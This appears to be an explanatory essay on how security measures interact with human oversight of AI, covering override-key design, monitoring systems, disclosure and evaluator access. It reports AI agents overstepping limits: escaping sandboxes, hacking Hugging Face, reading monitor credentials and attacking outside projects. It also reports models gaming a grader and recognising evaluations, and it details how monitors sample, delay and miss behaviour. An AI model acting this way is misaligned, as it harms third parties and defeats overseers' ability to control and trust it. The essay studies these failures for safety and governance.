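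But once three holders have rebuilt the key, somebody has a complete copy. It's often safer to give each holder a separate signing key and have the system obey only commands with three valid signatures. People who manage cryptocurrency call this a multisig. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that such a group could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze the agent.

Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing any one holder's key, and that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are all independent, the chance that an attacker can use the override with any three of the five keys is

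10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The overseers would be unable to act if at least three holders were unreachable. The same formula, with 10% in place of 5%, gives a chance of about 0.9% that this happens. With a single holder, both risks would be much higher, at 5% and 10%.

| Holders needed, out of five | Attacker can use the key | Overseers can't use the key |
|---|---|---|
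| Any one | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| Any two | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any three | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Any four | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring all five nearly eliminates abuse but leaves the key unusable 41% of the time. An organisation worried only about theft would choose this option and lose control of its system without being attacked. This is probably the clearest case of a security measure reducing control.

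An attacker who captures a key can also obstruct the overseers by refusing to sign. If captured holders count as unavailable too, the chance that the overseers can't gather three signatures rises from 0.9% to 2.4%, and the chance that they can't gather all five rises from 41% to 54%.

The holders' independence from one another matters more than the exact percentages. If all five use the same brand of security device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw exposes every one of them, the chance of abuse is about 1.1% when any three can act and 1.0% when all five must, so raising the threshold achieves almost nothing. Choosing holders who work in different organisations and use different equipment provides better protection than requiring more signatures.

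Different powers can also have different keys. Two signatures might be enough to pause the bank's agent, since a mistaken pause is usually easy to reverse, while changing its instructions could take four. In the example, the overseers would then be unable to pause it 0.05% of the time, and an attacker could change its instructions 0.003% of the time. But the attacker would have a 2.3% chance of pausing it, which might be too high for an agent that runs a hospital's equipment.

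Designers can also change what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the agent's permission to run expires every day unless three holders renew it. If too many holders are missing, the agent stops, which causes an outage instead of a loss of control. An attacker would need three keys to keep the agent running, but could disrupt the bank just by blocking three holders from renewing. The stop would be reliable only if the program that checks the renewals were strongly protected against tampering, so this design depends on integrity protection for control.

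### Attacks on oversight

Weak security can also take control away from people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses human oversight as if it were a computer application that could be attacked. Overseers receive operating data from the AI system, interpret it with other software, and send commands back. They also receive reports from users, instructions from their superiors and guidelines from an outside advisory board. An attacker could try to exploit any of these connections.

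The analysis relies on four requirements for effective oversight. Overseers must know enough about the system, be able to intervene, control their own actions, and have the right motives. An attacker has to defeat only one of these requirements. At a bank, an intruder could alter the monitoring data so that a misbehaving agent looked normal, or flood the network so that the stop command never arrived. A criminal could threaten the engineer on duty or bribe a colleague. Ditz and colleagues also warn that a hijacked AI agent might itself try to evade oversight.

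In the two-variable example, suppose an attacker secretly adds 5 to the output. The overseer sees y = x + 5 and tries to bring it to 0. If this works, x settles at −5, and the overseer believes nothing is wrong. The controls respond perfectly, but the attacker determines where x settles by choosing how much to add.

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitors, and the developer has no way to stop it. *Dan Braun's Shortform* argues that many people in AI safety treat model security as somebody else's problem, although weak security may make their own control measures less effective.

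Removing protection is therefore a poor way to regain control. An unprotected override gives attackers the same access as overseers, and attackers may use it first. Overseers need confidentiality for their credentials, integrity for the data they rely on, and availability for the channel that carries their commands.

### Which versions hold

Security does not necessarily reduce control, because many measures keep out attackers or the AI itself without reducing overseers' powers. But a system that excludes every administrator and survives every attempt to shut it down is beyond control almost by definition. Tornado Cash comes close to this. Spore.fun is a less certain example because its builders may have kept a way to shut it off.

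A narrower version of the argument holds for ordinary companies. A security measure reduces control when it leaves overseers without enough evidence to know when to act, or without an override that works in time. This can happen by accident if a company loses a signing key, sets a threshold too high, or can't run its business without the system. Companies can usually avoid this, but often only if someone plans for it before launch.

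The claim that any override creates some risk of abuse is also true, but the risk can be small. With independent holders, it may be far smaller than the risk of having no override. To find out whether its own override works, the bank has to test it rather than rely on a design document, by issuing a real stop command to both the main and backup systems on a day when two of the five holders are away.

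## What incident reports show about containment and monitoring

OpenAI had to issue a real stop command in July 2026, after hundreds of its AI agents took part in an attack on another company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that agents had acted against real outside parties during tests. In most of these cases, security and control failed together because the weakness that let the agents out also left their overseers temporarily unable to control them. In a few instances, though, one safeguard interfered with another.

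### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, on how well they could exploit software flaws. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no intended route to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces much of the incident to tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems were among those 198. The agents looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

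OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | Incident leaders still didn't grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
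| 5 July | An internal service had crashed under the agents' activity | Responders found that agents had administrator rights, rebuilt the service, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual requests | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

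On 27 June, staff had the evidence and the power to stop the test, and no security measure prevented them from doing so, but they misjudged what they saw. The 5 July discovery, like that of the Greek wiretaps, happened because the intruders broke something. The repair that followed lasted less than two days, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

The last delay also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets while responders investigated the alarm of 19 July. These secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Depending on what they allow, such credentials could let an intruder stop a monitor from detecting activity. The models also sometimes tried to alter records of their work to fool the automatic grader, but none of the attempts that OpenAI found had changed the logs its monitors read.

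Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, its investigators then asked Claude models to analyse the attack logs, but the provider's filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of live attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. This is a clear but mild case of a security measure hindering oversight, since the team had a substitute. Providers could approve incident responders in advance, but they would then have to keep attackers off the list.

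### Replaying the attack with newer monitors

The Spanish-language site Diario TI reports that OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised access, but wasn't running them on the July tests. It had focused its monitoring on the coding agents its staff use. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work covered.

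For sensitive work, monitoring has a fourth layer after the small classifiers, the AI reviewer and the investigating agent. This layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the small classifiers can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what they let through. If the sampling is independent, a single bad act that the classifiers miss has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If an operation involves 60 such acts, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample therefore protects much better against long campaigns than against one quick theft.

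According to NDTV Profit, training runs and staff coding sessions skip the classifiers, and the reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, the next check would come an average of 15 minutes after misbehaviour that started at a random moment.

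OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded July activity through it. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted in August, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false. With these monitors and this rule in place in July, staff would have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

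That is a good result, but OpenAI had spent weeks studying this incident and had improved its ability to find the same kinds of behaviour. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay. The replay also can't show how live agents would react to the monitor, which they might notice and respond to by behaving differently. And a replay of one attack can't measure false alarms, since a monitor that alerted staff to everything would have done just as well.

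The replay also leaves out how staff respond to alarms. On 27 June they received a true alarm, investigated it and let the test continue. A faster alarm helps only if the person who receives it makes a better decision, and frequent false alarms would make a better decision less likely.

### A fast alarm and a slow stop

An incident on 20 September tested the new monitors. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post without using the internet. When its offline searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with the task.

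The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, about five times the 30 minutes that the August rule allowed staff for deciding whether to stop it. An automatic stop had failed, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

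OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe enough to run, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it on 20 September. But OpenAI then found other agents that had used the same gap, and the monitors had rated some of those cases as less serious than they were, so the monitoring wasn't reliable. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports one cause: when an agent failed to get the information it requested, the monitoring system sometimes took this as a sign that the agent hadn't got out, although its requests had already left the sandbox. Comparing transcripts with network logs should catch that mistake.

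OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second pause in less than three months. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says frontier training has since run without live internet access.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number tied to an approved safety case. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions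 to handle the volume of requests.

This design doesn't require the job to follow commands. It also puts control ahead of availability, because every research job loses access to its model if Control Room fails. Control Room is therefore an obvious target for an attacker who wants to disrupt OpenAI's research, but disabling it wouldn't help an attacker keep an agent running.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. In September the decision took about two and a half hours, so deciding sooner would matter far more than reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do. The job's ordinary programs may also keep running after the model stops, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If an agent had already started a program that copies files, the copying could continue. OpenAI has not published an independent test of the system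 or a count of how often it has stopped a job, rightly or wrongly.

### Test incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so they didn't have to break through a barrier to get out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) nevertheless judges the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

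For its July testing, AISI deliberately left internet access on and the providers' cybersecurity safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Standard security monitoring caught this, and AISI says no harm resulted. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions during this testing, one of which involved reusing a credential that another company's agent had left in public. The agents had no explicit rules for using the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

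AISI then replayed the scenario to test how much clearer information would have helped. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When AISI asked it separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. A better briefing may still be worth writing, but it can't replace containment.

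At OpenAI and AISI, the testers had deliberately switched off safeguards, because a filter that blocks attacks also hides how well a model can carry them out. Overseers need that information to decide which protections a model requires, so security and oversight conflict here. The conflict is manageable if the barriers around a test get stronger whenever the safeguards inside it get weaker. In these tests, the barriers were too weak, wrongly configured or absent.

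Loss of control also harmed people's privacy. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users onto the internet in some incidents, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data in the Hugging Face incident. A company that monitored its agents less to protect users' data could expose that data through such leaks.

### Monitoring the company's own staff

Much of this monitoring covers employees as well as agents. OpenAI's system for internal coding agents reads the full record of each session, including everything the employee typed, the model's reasoning, and the results of every tool the agent used. AI News reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, reviewed these records and assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of an interaction ending. Possible anomalies go to people on OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams.

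OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work on its own for long periods, then withdrew it after failures that earlier tests hadn't revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks whole sessions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the employee, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. In a replay of earlier failures, the monitor missed only actions that OpenAI judged low in severity.

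Letting the employee decide keeps minor alarms away from the security team, so it intrudes less on privacy. This works if the employee is honest and paying attention. If the employee is in a hurry, or told the agent to do the forbidden thing, the alert also needs to go to someone else.

An employee might also ask the agent to draft a complaint about a manager or rearrange meetings around a medical appointment, and the record would include those requests. OpenAI's business customers can arrange for OpenAI staff to receive only a category and a severity level, but OpenAI's own employees have no such protection under the system AI News describes. Some of this difference is justified, because the work belongs to the company and its internal agents can reach systems that a customer's agent can't.

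The company could still use the same idea internally by sending the security team a safety signal first and requiring anyone to record a reason before opening the session. It could also forbid managers from using the records to judge performance. These limits would slow an investigation by a few minutes, but they would make staff less likely to move sensitive work to tools that nobody monitors. They would also improve security, because an archive of every coding session at an AI company would be very valuable to a thief.

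### Evidence that may become weaker

All these monitors depend on features of today's models that may not last. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four sources of evidence available to overseers: a model's written reasoning, its internal activity, its actions, and its communication with other agents.

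The written reasoning may be the most fragile source of evidence. It was very useful in OpenAI's investigation, because the July models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the grader. But developers could adopt designs in which a model reasons internally and writes none of it down. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace current ones. Also, if developers penalise a model during training for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that supervising the reasoning during training might improve safety overall, even if it made the reasoning less informative.

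Monitoring a model's internal activity helps only as long as people can interpret it, and more capable models might represent things in ways that don't match human concepts. Actions should remain visible, but they don't reveal why a model acted, and they become harder to judge as the work becomes harder for people to understand. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the July research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about the same, while the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

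Pre-release tests are losing value because models increasingly recognise them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests and all of them count, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. If only the 40 tests in which it showed no suspicion count, that limit rises to about 7%.

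Newer models may be safer but harder to check. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra in those terms when OpenAI released it in September. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, considers present oversight "pretty decent" but suspects that overseers are now "on easy-mode". This also matters for the dispute over retention, because keeping every transcript for 30 days reduces privacy equally whether or not the transcripts contain the model's real reasoning, but provides much less security if they don't.

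### Incidents missing from the record

OpenAI has published more about its failures than most companies, but it disclosed some of them late. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Nine days later, the company disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By late September, it had acknowledged dozens of incidents.

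These numbers can't show which company has the safest agents, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

Some incidents came to light only because records of them still existed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. If it had deleted its research logs after 30 days, as many services do with customers' data, it would probably never have found out. Even a complete archive doesn't help investigators find behaviour that nobody yet knows how to search for.

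Outsiders occasionally find signs of an incident first. In September the research organisation Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the chatbot incident. OpenAI hadn't answered Fortune's questions about this when Kahn's article appeared. OpenAI's logs could probably show whether the agent did so, but Transluce doesn't have access to them.

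## Overseeing AI developers without exposing their secrets

OpenAI has good reason to let very few people see its agents' logs, which can contain working attacks, other companies' passwords and details of unreleased models. Developers guard a model's weights even more closely, because anyone who steals them gets a finished model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards.

### How well developers guard their models

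Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, ten people, several months |
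| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, 100 people, a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, 1,000 people, years |

The study recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored machines and giving fewer people access to the weights. It concluded that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

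Developers are still some way from the top of this scale. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, including approval by two people for access to the weights. The controls are meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, which puts them at roughly SL3. Google DeepMind recommends different RAND levels depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. No developer has publicly shown that it meets SL5. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, admits to errors in the company's processes, including those for security, and concludes that this standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

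Anthropic's controls also limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, and 10 gigabytes a day could leave without raising an alarm. A thief would need 100 days to copy the model, and an investigator would need ten days to take out 100 gigabytes of agent transcripts. Staff access rules hinder outsiders too. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports that in 2025 the company introduced clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. Regulators, evaluators and journalists have no role in the company, so they can see nothing unless someone makes an exception.

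Each exception gives attackers another target. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for several developers, had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its infrastructure, but it believes they got no sensitive information. METR's secrecy rules resemble those of the companies it evaluates. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see what it writes, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff shouldn't confirm that they lack access to a model, since colleagues could then work out by elimination who has it. These rules make leaks less likely, but they leave fewer colleagues able to catch a mistake in an evaluation.

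### What Anthropic's risk reports leave out

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, with some passages removed. Its April report, on Claude Mythos Preview, gives two reasons for removing text. The text might help people misuse AI, or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's technical staff and an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the argument can read the full version, and the company promised it to some outside reviewers. It asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

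Some of the cuts affect important steps in the argument. Anthropic removed material from its discussions of whether we can learn much about the new model from experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, and of whether the training tasks reward power-seeking. Public readers can follow the conclusions there but can't check all the evidence. In another Anthropic risk report, one entry in the contents list reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers don't even know the appendix's subject.

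Outside reviewers partly make up for this. METR (2025) read both versions of an earlier pilot report and judged the redactions justified on balance. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the full text and assessed the scope of the cuts and the reasons given for them. This is useful evidence that Anthropic wasn't using secrecy to hide a weak argument, but the public has to trust METR's judgement, and Anthropic chose the reviewer. Anthropic says that since 29 April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

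The public versions still contain embarrassing admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) is based on the August report, which disclosed a gap of about eleven months in the filters.

After Claude models broke into outside systems, members of the US Congress wanted more than a report. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they asked Anthropic to release the incident logs to the public. Outsiders could then check the company's account, but other attackers might also learn how the models got in. A second letter from the same office listed questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including whether the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Giving the logs to a few cleared investigators would probably have served Congress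 better than full publication or a written answer.

### The terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators, which might protect secrets but could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

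The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better than those talks had suggested. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

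Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged papers or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter a great deal if developers adopt designs that let models reason without writing anything down, because evaluators would need to know about the design to judge how much monitoring misses.

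OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. So if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a safety test, but no record showed this and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

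Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For example, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. That criticism seems fair, although the agreements do give evaluators training data, unreleased models and monitoring records that outsiders rarely see.

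METR says it has used this kind of access to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks, with a colleague from Redwood Research, and to run a similar exercise at Anthropic. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but needed six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the transcripts. OpenAI redacted some of their report. The investigators stood by their findings, but said their fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted it. A contract that guarantees editorial freedom doesn't remove this pressure if the company can decide not to invite the evaluator back.

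Money can create the same pressure. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while METR uses its own funds, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says that in the long run the money for evaluations should come from a shared pool or governments.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This arrangement could be especially useful to government agencies, which may need to test a model on classified material.

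### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before signing those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni heard he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual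 property, and denies sharing any.

Wang's case involved an executive's email. She says she once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three add that Wang told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive message, and that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

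OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

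Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence or specified the acts. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a written rule that colleagues commonly ignored. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI has since signed a new agreement with METR, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

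Whatever the facts, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. The researchers' letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. A written list of what staff may share, and with whom, would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

### What the law makes companies record and disclose

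California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased weights. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying bargain, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims.

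The law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is a sensible compromise, since an investigator can later use that text to check whether a company misused the exception.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs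 to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives METR a confidential document depends mostly on the employer's own rules, which are the subject of the dispute at OpenAI. Illinois will go further than California on outside checks. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, the state's SB 315 will require large developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

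The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of these models and to evaluate the models, if necessary through access to source code. The Commission has a duty to keep the information it obtains confidential.

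The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications will have to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act. The conflict between them is limited because the AI Act requires a record of events and generally not full conversations. The bank could keep the time, the model version, the score and the name of any employee who overruled it for six months, replace applicants' names with codes, and delete the text sooner. Its lawyers would still need to decide how much text an appeal or an audit requires. If the bank used the same model only to write software or detect payment fraud, the AI Act's high-risk rules would normally not apply, so the bank couldn't cite them to justify keeping every prompt.

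### Verifying a training run without revealing it

Laws like SB 53 rely on developers to report how they train their models. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such reports in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit's scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, each AI chip records a hash, or short fingerprint, of the weights in its memory. The owner can't alter this log.
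2. During training, the developer saves a transcript containing the data, the settings, the code and regular copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all large chip purchases and read their logs.
4. The developer has to match every logged hash to a training run it has declared. A hash without a match suggests a secret run.
5. On computers that both sides trust, inspectors rerun parts of the transcript, confirm that they produce the recorded weights, and check whether the run obeyed the rules.

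The hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights. The rerun needs the real weights and data, but the trusted computers can be kept in the developer's building and release only the verdict.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of a company's chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for a secret run that leaves a trace on each. A random sample of 150 chips would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%, chance of including at least one of them. If the company spread the same work over ten months on 200 chips, a single inspection would catch it only 26% of the time, but ten monthly inspections would catch it 95% of the time. The calculation fails if the company owns chips that aren't on the register.

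Rerunning the work exactly is difficult because computers round numbers. Adding the same figures in a different order can give slightly different results, and these differences grow during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh dealt with this by training at higher precision and recording which way certain numbers were rounded. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia processor with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. If two parties disagree about the outcome of a million training steps, they can compare fingerprints at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. After about 20 comparisons, they need to rerun only one step.

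A dishonest developer could also lie about which training data it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check based on the fact that a model usually does slightly better on text it has just learned from than on similar text it hasn't seen. Inspectors can test each saved copy of the weights for this advantage. If it is missing on data the model supposedly just saw, the transcript is probably false. In tests on small language models, the method caught the known types of forgery, but there is no proof that it would catch a cleverer one.

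Research on checking training continued in 2026. *OVIG* uses gradients, the corrections a model computes at each training step, and *Training Witnesses* aims to make training trustworthy even if the trainer isn't.

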